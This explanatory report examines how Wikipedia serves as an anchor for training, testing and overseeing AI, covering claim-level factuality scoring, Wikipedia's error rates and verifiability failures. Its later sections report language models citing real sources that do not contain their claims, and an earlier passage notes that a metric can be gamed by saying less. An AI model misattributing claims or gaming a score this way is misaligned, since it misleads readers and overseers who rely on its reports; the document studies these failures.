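# Keeping human-curated reference works reliable for training, testing and overseeing AI: what Wikipedia shows

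## Reference works and how AI developers and overseers use them

A reference corpus is a body of text that people select, write and correct so that others can look things up in it. Examples include encyclopedias, dictionaries and the databases in which biologists record what they know about each protein. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, train their models on such works and test the models' statements against them. People who supervise AI systems also consult them to check whether a particular answer is true. An anchor is a reference corpus that someone uses as the standard for training, testing or checking an AI system.

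Machine-written text is text whose wording a language model produced, whether or not a person reviewed it. This definition excludes older kinds of automation, such as rambot, a program that in 2002 turned United States census data into short Wikipedia articles about American towns by filling in a template that a person had worded. Since chatbots became common, researchers who want purely human prose have had to use older text. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), a collection of passages for testing software that spots machine-written text, uses the last version of each Wikipedia article from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

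### How Wikipedia is organised

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia founded in 2001 and written by volunteers. Anyone can edit most pages, and changes usually appear at once, without anyone approving them first. Each page has a public history that contains its earlier versions and lists the time of every edit and the account or IP address that made it, so a reader can compare any two versions and find out who added a sentence and when. An editor who objects to a change can revert it, which means restoring an earlier version.

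Each article has a discussion page where editors argue over disputed wording. They aim for consensus, which depends more on the strength of the arguments than on a count of votes. The community has made some volunteers administrators, who can delete pages, protect pages from editing and block accounts. Administrators have no special authority over what an article should say about its subject.

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each governs itself. The English, German and Korean editions, for example, have their own administrators and rules, and an article in one need not be a translation of its counterpart in another. Even basic rules can differ. On the German edition, most readers don't see a newcomer's edit until an experienced editor has checked it, while the English edition applies a similar check to only a small number of pages.

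The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, hosts all of this. It runs the servers, maintains the software and raises the money, but does not write the articles. Part of the money comes from companies that pay for high-volume access. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports that these companies now include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as well as Google.

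### Training

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Wikipedia is convenient to include because its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text as long as they give credit, and anyone can download a whole edition as a file.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models whose developers publish their training data, describes how the developers prepared text from Wikipedia. They took the English and Simple English editions, together with the textbook collection Wikibooks, from a snapshot with a cut-off date of March 2023. A snapshot is a copy taken at one moment, so it lacks any corrections made later. A program stripped out the formatting codes, and a filter removed every document of 25 words or fewer, mostly template pages and pages the program had failed to read. That left 3.69 billion tokens (the words and word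 fragments that models process) in a pool of 9.31 trillion.

To decide how much of each source to use, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each model did, and used the results to calculate which mixture should work best. Ordinary web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%, or 2.51 billion tokens, which was less than one full copy of their available text. The mix repeated some other sources several times, expanding a set of mathematical web pages from 34.1 billion tokens to 152 billion.

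This small share probably understates the model's exposure to Wikipedia, because it counts only the dedicated copy, and a crawl of the web also picks up Wikipedia pages and sites that republish them. The percentage also depends heavily on how much other text is in the mixture. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a research project with much smaller models, uses a mixture that is 6.0% Wikipedia. The amount of Wikipedia text is similar, at 3.62 billion tokens, but the whole mixture is about a hundred times smaller than Olmo 3's.

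A full account of a source's weight should therefore include its size, the number of passes the model makes over it, and its resulting share of the total. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives all three for every source in its training data. Companies that sell leading models tend to disclose far less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training data only by broad origin: the public internet, partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Outsiders cannot work out Wikipedia's weight from that description.

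### Evaluation

A page of prose is harder to check against a reference than a one-word answer, because it mixes true statements with false ones, often within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *FActScore*, with a method that later tests still build on. They asked models for biographies, split each biography into single claims, and looked up every claim in the English Wikipedia. The score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

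Suppose a model writes that Eric Hacker is an American baseball pitcher who was once named International League Pitcher of the Year. Wikipedia supports two of the three claims in this sentence, that Hacker is American and that he is a baseball pitcher, but it lists only a Pitcher of the Week award. Min and colleagues found this mix-up in the output of PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. With two of its three claims supported, the sentence scores 66.7%. Under a stricter rule that fails any sentence containing an error, it would score zero, the same as a sentence with nothing right in it.

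Written out, the score of a response *y* against a knowledge source *C* is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

and a model's overall score is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average, and nothing in the formula rewards completeness. A model can raise its score by saying less.

For the original study, the researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the split. A second group of annotators then marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, despite its search engine, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Because the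 human work cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model judges each claim against them. They estimated its error rate at under 2%.

The score measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. When PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's films, the claim counted as an error because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. A true fact missing from Wikipedia would also count as an error, and a mistake in Wikipedia can become a mistake in the score. The researchers acknowledged this dependence. Their definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies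 and Wikipedia because the pair met those conditions reasonably well.

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 still use Wikipedia. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which adds a measure of how many important facts a response leaves out, reuses the 183 biography subjects with Wikipedia as its main evidence. *IUQ* (2026), a study of how to estimate a model's uncertainty, fetches the relevant article, cuts it into passages and has a language model mark each claim correct or incorrect. The researchers also hand-picked 50 prompts on subjects with Wikipedia entries from a second test set, LongFact, and checked the claims in the responses against Wikipedia. LongFact's creators had proposed using Google Search, but the *IUQ* researchers wanted results that others could reproduce, which is easier with a fixed article than with changing search results.

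The largest recent example is Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of four tests, two of which draw heavily on Wikipedia. One consists of 2,104 short questions that a model must answer from memory, such as what the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene is. An AI model with a search tool drafted the answers, and the team kept only questions for which the search had found a supporting Wikipedia page. It then removed every question that any of five openly available models could answer. Human annotators checked the remaining questions against the wider web and also had to find a Wikipedia page confirming each answer, or the question was dropped. The team required this because developers widely assume that Wikipedia is a significant part of every model's training data, so a model that answered wrongly had very likely seen the fact and failed to recall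 it. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 76.4%.

The second FACTS test measures how well models use a search engine. Of its 1,884 questions, 1,200 were derived from Wikipedia material. Of these, 932 replace a name with an indirect description, and 268 require facts from several articles. One requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers.

Other developers have used the same biography prompts but checked the responses against different evidence. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on FActScore's prompts. Another OpenAI model, o3, listed the claims in each response and checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web. About 1.0% of claims were wrong for the version called gpt-5-thinking when it could also browse (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*), and about 3.7% when it could not (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). Models have clearly improved since 2023,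 but these figures can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because in 2023 a claim that Wikipedia did not support counted against the model, while OpenAI's checker could look anywhere on the web and could mark a claim "unsure".

A web search may well lead back to Wikipedia, so the change is only partial, but it does make the standard harder to identify. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for repairing false claims in long answers, defines the score relative to a source that the tester chooses, which can be Wikipedia, Google Search or any other collection of documents. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked 495 biography prompts against web search results and found that changing the evidence source shifted the scores more than any of the training methods they compared.

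Several of those training methods blur the line between testing and training by using the claim score as a reward. In one, called FLAME, the developers have a model write several answers to the same question, rank the answers by the share of supported claims, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The reference work then shapes the model even if the model never reads it. The results so far are poor. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual and found that none significantly outperformed the model it started from on a common set of tests. One reward gave credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained claims unrelated to the prompt.

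### Oversight

Oversight means checking what an AI system does, during training or in use, and correcting it when necessary. Researchers choose the prompts for a test like FActScore in advance, but an overseer has to judge whatever the system writes, often on unfamiliar subjects, and so has to look things up.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then asked other people and an AI judge to assess the sentences using a search engine. The AI judge follows a fixed routine. Given a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C, it separates the claims, searches, and copies out quotations stating that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.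 It then explains how the evidence bears on each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence.

The AI judge agreed with the trained raters on 87.7% of sentences, while individual people agreed with them on 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI judge 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the valid runs as its confidence. But on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human judges. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI judge raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

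It rose further, to 91.3%, when the people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI judge had found. Showing them the judge's verdicts and reasoning as well was less useful, because they tended to follow the judge when it was wrong. But in a later round, with more practised raters, the quotations made no significant difference.

The judges in this experiment consulted the open web, but an overseer with a narrower question might open a single Wikipedia article. Either way, their verdict depends on the text they find.

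### What an anchor needs

Across training, testing and oversight, a reference corpus that serves as an anchor needs:

- few errors;
- claims that a reader can check;
- legitimate decisions about what goes in and what stays out;
- quick repair when someone damages a page or makes a mistake;
- independence from the AI system that it helps to check;
- copies that carry the corrections, so that an error does not live on in a snapshot after editors have removed it from the page.

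## Accuracy: the reference's own errors and what they do to a test

The accuracy of a reference corpus is the share of its claims that are true. It differs from completeness, which depends on what the corpus leaves out, and from neutrality, since an article can give a one-sided picture by selecting only certain true claims. It also differs from internal consistency, which means that no claim contradicts another, because a corpus can repeat the same wrong birth year everywhere without contradicting itself. Contradictions are still a useful sign of errors, since if two articles give different birth years for the same person, at least one of them is wrong.

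Tests like FActScore measure agreement with a corpus, which can differ from truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests for false statements by language models, recommends that the makers of each test specify whether its labels stand for truth or for agreement with a corpus. If human raters all compare an answer with the same reference text, their agreement shows that the answer matches the text, but the text may be wrong.

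### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Early evidence on Wikipedia's accuracy came mostly from experts comparing it with commercial encyclopedias. In 2005 the journal Nature asked reviewers to assess 42 science topics. They found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia's articles and 123 in Encyclopædia Britannica's, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica objected that reviewers had seen only excerpts of some articles and had counted differences of editorial opinion as errors. Nature stood by the result. People still cite it, as Smallbones and Kolbe (2025) point out in *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*, an article in The Signpost, a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers.

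A test that scores single claims needs an error rate per claim, not per article, because a long article has more chances to go wrong than a short one. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates a rate per claim, but only for contradictions. Its program, CLAIRE, takes one claim and searches the rest of the English Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. A language model runs a search, reads the passages it finds and uses them to choose the next search. It can also check whether two similar names belong to the same person, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision. In one case, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's article gave a birth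 date in February 1902, which would make him 34.

The team drew 700 claims at random from a Wikipedia snapshot dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and the human check confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. At 99% confidence, the rate could be between 1.6% and 5.0%, which would be 37.6 million to 121.9 million claims across all of Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. It probably missed some, since their best results came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

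They applied the same procedure to two tests built on Wikipedia. AmbigQA is a set of questions that are each supposed to have only one answer, but for 4.0% of them (plus or minus 1.1 points) another passage in Wikipedia contradicted that answer. In FEVEROUS, a system has to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Among the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) conflicted with other evidence in Wikipedia, so the label depended on which article the test's makers had happened to use. One of these claims concerns a French title that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received in 1515. The summary box in the article on the title gave a date 23 years earlier, the year he was born. The date was still uncorrected when Bayer (2025) reviewed the study in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*.

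A contradiction rate is only a rough guide to the error rate. When two claims conflict, the sampled one may be true. If it is true half the time, a contradiction rate of 3.3% means that under 2% of claims are wrong. But CLAIRE cannot find a false claim that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, and there may be many of these, because many minor facts appear in only one article. A few per cent is a reasonable working figure for the error rate, but it could be too high or too low.

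Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a set of 955 claims for testing programs that look for contradictions. They started from about 50,000 articles that editors have marked as important, split a sample of the text into 89,300 claims, and used a simple automatic filter to keep those most likely to conflict with something. Human annotators discarded claims that misrepresented their source paragraph, then judged the rest while viewing CLAIRE's evidence and its arguments for both verdicts. Annotators from outside the team averaged 6.5 minutes per claim. Together with the team, they found contradictions for 331 of the claims, or 34.7%. The filter raised that share, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

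More than half of the 331 contradictions (54.7%) involve numbers, and 23.0% involve numbers that differ by one, often a year in a historical article. Another 10.6% come from different definitions of the same term, so neither article is necessarily wrong.

On its own, CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3% of the claims in the test half of WikiCollide, compared with the 59.0% it would have scored by labelling every claim consistent. Its false alarms included rounded figures, facts about different dates and people who share a name. It was more useful as an assistant to eight experienced editors, who found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice, including search engines and chatbots.

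### Errors in individual articles

Comparing a page with outside sources can catch errors that a search for contradictions misses. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes a test on featured articles, the 0.1% of English articles that hold the community's highest quality rating after a review that covers accuracy. Every day for a month from 5 October 2025, Bayer, a Wikipedian with more than 50,000 edits, asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in the featured article on the main page. It reported 56 possible errors in 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 of them (68%), rejected 13, and judged four inconclusive and one not applicable. Of the 31 articles, 28 had at least one confirmed error.

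Some of these errors were old. The article on the Gunpowder Plot had called Worcestershire's sheriff the "Sheriff of Worcester" for almost 16 years. Others were recent. A week before an article on a snooker tournament reached the main page, an editor tidying the prose had apparently misread "foul" as "four" and changed the number of penalties a player had needed. ChatGPT also raised several false alarms because it misread Wikipedia's formatting codes and reported gaps where readers see text. In another case, ChatGPT relied on the ancient historian Polybius to dispute a date that the article had taken from a 2007 book, which ChatGPT probably could not open.

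Other editors challenged parts of the result. The main page favours variety and recently promoted articles, so the 31 were not a random sample of the roughly 6,800 featured articles. One editor also disputed one of the confirmed errors. An article said that Britain's fourpence and threepence coins "could not co-exist", and ChatGPT flagged this because both had circulated for ten years. The editor thought the original wording was fine and complained that Bayer's replacement added a doubt that was not in the source. Without that case the count would be 27 articles, or 87%.

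In 2025, the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung examined more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles in the German Wikipedia. An AI system flagged suspicious passages, the newspaper's archive staff reviewed them, and an article counted as defective only if two people were convinced that something in it was wrong. More than a third of the articles had problems, and Nieberg (2026), in *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*, puts the figure at 40%. At least 20% contained outdated information, according to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, and almost as many contained something that had never been correct. One article gave the number of Indonesian speakers as 160 million, though the number passed 200 million long ago.

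Even with two reviewers, some findings were wrong. The newspaper had disputed the German article's account of where Scotland's A99 road ends, but it later admitted its mistake, according to Smallbones and Kolbe. The same kind of search also works on other curated collections. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

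The share of articles with an error is much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. If every claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an article with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 230 claims, that probability is 90%. So Bayer's result is compatible with about 99% of the claims in featured articles being true.

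### What the errors do to a test

Suppose a test consists of true-or-false claims. The model gives the wrong verdict on a share *m* of them, and the reference is wrong on a share *r*. If the two kinds of error are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$D = m(1-r) + r(1-m)$$

The first term covers claims that the model gets wrong and the reference gets right. The second covers the reverse, which the test also counts as model errors. If both are wrong about a true-or-false claim, their answers match, so the test marks the model correct.

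With *m* = 2% and *r* = 3%, the first term is 1.94% and the second is 2.94%, so the model appears to be wrong 4.88% of the time. The model was right in 60% of these apparent errors. The table keeps the reference's error rate at 3% and varies the model's.

| Model's true error rate | Measured error rate | Share of measured errors in which the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 37% |
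| 2% | 4.88% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.94% | 75% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

A fixed error rate in the reference therefore matters more as models improve. Once the model is more accurate than the reference (*m* < *r*), most of the errors found by the test are the reference's own. Leading models may already be that accurate on some tasks. OpenAI reported that about 1.0% of claims by gpt-5-thinking with browsing were wrong, though that check used the open web.

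The test can still rank models, since better models score better on average as long as *r* is below one half (*D* then rises with *m*). But progress looks smaller than it is. A model that halves its error rate from 2% to 1% cuts its measured error rate by only 19%, from 4.88% to 3.94%, and chance could easily hide that difference on a small test.

If *r* were known exactly, a tester could correct for it by solving the equation for the model's error rate:

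$$m = \frac{D-r}{1-2r}$$

With a measured rate of 4.88% and *r* = 3%, the formula gives a model error rate of 2%. But nobody knows Wikipedia's error rate that precisely. If it were 1.6%, the bottom of Semnani and colleagues' range for contradictions, the model error rate would be 3.4%. At 5.0%, the top of the range, the formula gives a number slightly below zero. The uncertainty about Wikipedia's error rate is larger than the model error rate the test is supposed to measure.

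All this depends on independence. A model that has learned a false claim from the reference will agree with it and score a point.

### Checking the disputed items by hand

Testers can have a person check each claim on which the model and the reference disagree, instead of assuming the reference is right. In the example with error rates of 2% for the model and 3% for the reference, a test of 1,000 claims produces about 49 disagreements, few enough for a person to check. A perfect checker would find the model right in 29 of them, which would bring the model's measured error rate down to 1.94%, close to the true 2%. The test would then miss only the errors that the model and the reference share, fewer than one in 1,000 claims.

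This works in practice. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how experts re-graded apparent errors on physics tests. They separated the models' real mistakes from correct answers that the grading program had failed to recognise in an unfamiliar form, and from cases where the problem or its reference solution was faulty. After re-grading, the best models scored close to the maximum on leading tests. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a study of software that corrects false claims, likewise found that inconsistent labels in the test data had penalised some of the software's valid output.

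The number of disputes can be much larger than 49 in 1,000. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) ran four language models on several fact-checking tests and found that at least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples. The researchers moved some of these to a separate collection because they were too ambiguous for any firm label. A tester who compares several models needs to check every label that any of them disagreed with and then rescore them all, because correcting only the labels that one model disagreed with would favour that model.

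Undisputed items can be wrong too. *TamilEOT* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often this happens in a collection of Tamil telephone recordings labelled by whether the speaker has finished. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% where they disagreed. Because the sources agreed more often than not, about 15% of all the wrong labels were on undisputed recordings, and a review of the disputed ones alone would have missed them. The estimate rests on one person's verdicts on 197 clips, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong.

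An AI judge costs less than a human checker but may miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image-recognition tests, AI judges missed almost all the wrong labels that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A.

Hand checking is also practical only for a finished test of moderate size. When developers train a model by rewarding agreement with a reference, a program scores far more answers than people could review, and it penalizes the model whenever the model is right and the reference is wrong. If the model were wrong 2% of the time and the reference 3%, about 60% of the penalties would be for correct answers.

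## Verifiability: whether the cited source says what the article says

Verifiability is Wikipedia's requirement that a reader can find each claim in a published, reliable source. Readers who doubt a claim usually start with its footnote. Verifiability differs from accuracy, since a respectable book can be wrong and some true claims have never been published.

### The three core content policies

Verifiability is one of the English Wikipedia's three core content policies, along with no original research and neutral point of view. The policy's April 2024 wording requires a footnote for every quotation and for anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must directly support the claim, meaning the information appears in it explicitly. The editor who adds or restores the material has the burden of proof, and others may remove it if a required footnote is missing.

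The rule against original research excludes anything that no reliable source has published, including new conclusions that an editor draws by combining sources. A Wikimedia Foundation researcher gives a borderline example in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where staff and volunteers plan Wikipedia's software. An editor had written that future missions may coat spacecraft walls with paints derived from radiation-resistant fungi. The cited article discussed such paints in the context of space travel, but the researcher found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim unsupported.

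Neutral point of view means an article presents the significant views in reliable sources roughly in proportion to their prominence. The sources don't have to be neutral. Where they disagree, the article attributes each view to the people who hold it.

Editors need sources to settle disputes because most of them are strangers to one another, often writing under pseudonyms, and nobody can easily confirm who is an expert. If two editors disagree about the date of a battle, both of them can check the same book, as can a reader who trusts neither. An older version of the policy described this standard as "verifiability, not truth". According to The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, the test in that version was whether readers could check the material, "not whether editors think unsourced material is true". Some people took the slogan to mean that truth doesn't matter on Wikipedia, and by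 2024 it remained only in a note to the policy.

### How editors rate sources

The policy calls for publications with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, such as academic journals, university textbooks and reputable newspapers. It excludes most self-published material and Wikipedia itself. Reliability also depends on the claim. For example, a newspaper may be a good source for an election result but a poor one for the effects of a drug.

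Editors take doubtful cases to a public discussion page, the reliable sources noticeboard. In March 2024, an editor pointed out there (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*) that USA Today, then rated "generally reliable", was running "contributor" posts that had no editorial oversight and were essentially advertising. When a publication keeps coming up, editors summarise the past discussions in a public list, Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The list is not a policy, and it covers only these recurring cases, so being absent from it doesn't count against a publication.

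A source's rating can change as the publication changes. Ars Technica's *AI-generated articles prompt Wikipedia to downgrade CNET's reliability rating* reports that the list divides the technology site's history into three periods. Editors consider CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it. They saw editorial standards decline after the sale and could not agree on a rating. They consider CNET generally unreliable from November 2022 to January 2023, because it was using an AI tool to produce articles full of factual errors. TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating* reports that those articles carried the byline "CNET Money Staff", so readers could not have told from the byline that a machine had written them.

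Editors can use a publication's rating to judge how far to trust what it prints, but someone still has to open the cited article and check whether the claim is there.

### Four cases

Wikipedia's verifiability rule keeps out some true information, and a model can lose points on a test like FActScore for stating it. Suppose a retired engineer correctly describes, from memory, how her team built a bridge. Other editors may delete the passage, and it can't go back in if nobody has published the account. If a source exists but the article doesn't cite it, an editor can find it or add a "citation needed" tag. Many claims in Wikipedia have no citation, according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), which presents software for finding them.

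A reliable source can still be wrong. If a newspaper prints the wrong birth year, a Wikipedia article can repeat the error and cite it correctly, though the footnote at least shows where the error came from. Editors may leave the claim out, since the policy doesn't require them to include everything verifiable, and Wikipedia's essay "Verifiable but not false" urges them not to repeat known falsehoods. But someone has to notice the mistake first, most likely because another source gives a different year.

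A reader can catch a citation to an invented source by searching for the work, and software can do much of the searching. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program that looks up each cited work in scholarly databases, compares the details and labels the citation as exact, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. The program was right 88.9% of the time on a test drawn from 982 physics citations, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It does not check whether the work supports the claim.

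**A real source may not contain the claim.** Wikipedia calls this failed verification, and it is the hardest of the four to spot because the footnote looks normal until someone reads the source. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had machine-written passages citing real but off-topic German and French works. The French one was about a different organism.

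A claim that fails verification may still be true, and another source may support it, but the reader can't tell from the source cited. A test that compares a model's answer only with the article, without checking the cited sources, can't distinguish such claims from those that their sources support.

### Wiki Education's check of 178 articles

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that trains people, mostly university students, to write for Wikipedia. It brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In January 2026 it described its experience with chatbots in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

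Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the text.

Wiki Education had expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, about 12, contained any. More than two-thirds, or at least 119, failed verification. Wiki Education uses this term for an article with a plausible sentence that cites a real, relevant-sounding source that does not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

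The staff moved recent articles back to their authors' draft pages and cut others down to a few lines. They proposed the worst for deletion, though other editors cancelled several of those proposals. This probably took far longer than the authors had spent writing the articles. Most of the edits the staff had to undo had seemed acceptable at first glance.

Staff did not check a matched set of human-written articles, so the study can't show how much more often the flagged ones failed. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough baseline. It examined 1,485 English biographies that were not selected for machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the sentences into single claims and looked for supporting evidence in the cited sources. Of the claims in the body of the articles, 26.5% had no support in the sources that were openly available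 online. The opening sections normally summarise the body and often have no footnotes of their own, but 19.3% of their claims appeared nowhere else in the article. The published version of July 2026 puts the two figures at about 30% and 22%.

Alaexis, a volunteer who built a tool for checking citations, estimates in *AI Source Verification* that a much lower share of references, 2% to 5%, have a genuine accuracy problem. Walden and colleagues instead counted every small detail missing from the accessible source, even if a book or a footnote elsewhere in the paragraph might have covered it. A model also produced their labels, and on a pilot set of 160 claims its agreement with human annotators was only moderate, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another.

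On either baseline, "more than two-thirds of articles" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share of articles with at least one bad citation is much higher than the share of citations that are bad, as with factual errors. If faults are independent, an article with ten citations has a 40% chance of containing a bad one when 5% of citations are bad, and a 95% chance when 26.5% are. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is stronger evidence, because even the higher baseline implies that most cited sentences in an ordinary article pass.

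The result has other limits. New editors in one organisation's programmes wrote the articles, and an experienced Wikipedian using the same chatbot might have checked its footnotes. The reviewers knew that software had flagged every article they read. The text came from models available up to mid-2025.

### Newer models

Wiki Education's mid-2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that chatbots still frequently attach claims to sources that don't contain them. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the person who added it to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it came from. If they can, the text may return.

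Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a panel on 2 September 2026 at which Ross discussed verifiability. Ross said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found some failure of verifiability in every piece of student text that Pangram flagged. Both were describing text already under suspicion, and neither gave a failure rate.

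In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions and asked for reports with citations. A program extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page, and tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. Four of the leading models scored as follows.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
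|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Wiki Education's staff had found the same pattern by hand: the sources were real and relevant but often lacked the claim. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of which information came from which source as they gather more material.

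The scores may be somewhat too harsh. A language model made the final judgement and failed any claim it was uncertain about. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant to cover fewer. The test used research reports, not encyclopedia articles. The models tested were from early 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

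One possible cause is that language models can cite a document without having drawn the statement from it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model could then state something it learned in training and cite whichever retrieved document looks closest. The statement might well be true, which would fit Ross's remark about accurate facts.

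### How software checks a claim against its source

People have been trying to automate this check for several years. In 2022, Meta announced SIDE, a system that could scan hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia citations at once and search the web for better sources. When its developers showed Wikipedia users its suggestions beside the existing citations, 21% preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing ones and 39% had no preference, according to Scientific American.

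In early 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation began a new trial of a program that checks citations in several steps, each of which can go wrong. The program extracts the claim attached to a footnote, downloads the source, strips out menus and other clutter, and asks a language model whether the remaining text supports the claim.

Extracting the claim is hard because most sentences contain several. The Foundation's researcher gives the example of a sentence saying that the rock band Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the signing but not the year, or the year but not that the band was among the first. The first fifty claims the researcher examined had an average of 4.5 such components. Sentences with several footnotes are also a problem, because each source may support only part of the sentence. A volunteer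 reports in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* that existing tools can't handle such sentences.

Downloading the source fails more often. In a sample of citations that editors added to the English Wikipedia in December 2025, about 10% had no web link or no clear claim, often because the source was a book. Roughly a quarter of the websites blocked the program, and another 10% or so returned a page without the relevant text, for example because of a paywall. In all, the program could not evaluate almost half of the citations, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

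The researcher also read 51 of the sources, all cited by editors with fewer than ten edits, to see what a correct verdict would be. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages or would not open. Many of the partly supported claims were probably true and lacked only a detail. The sample is tiny, and the researcher expects the failure rate across Wikipedia to be much lower.

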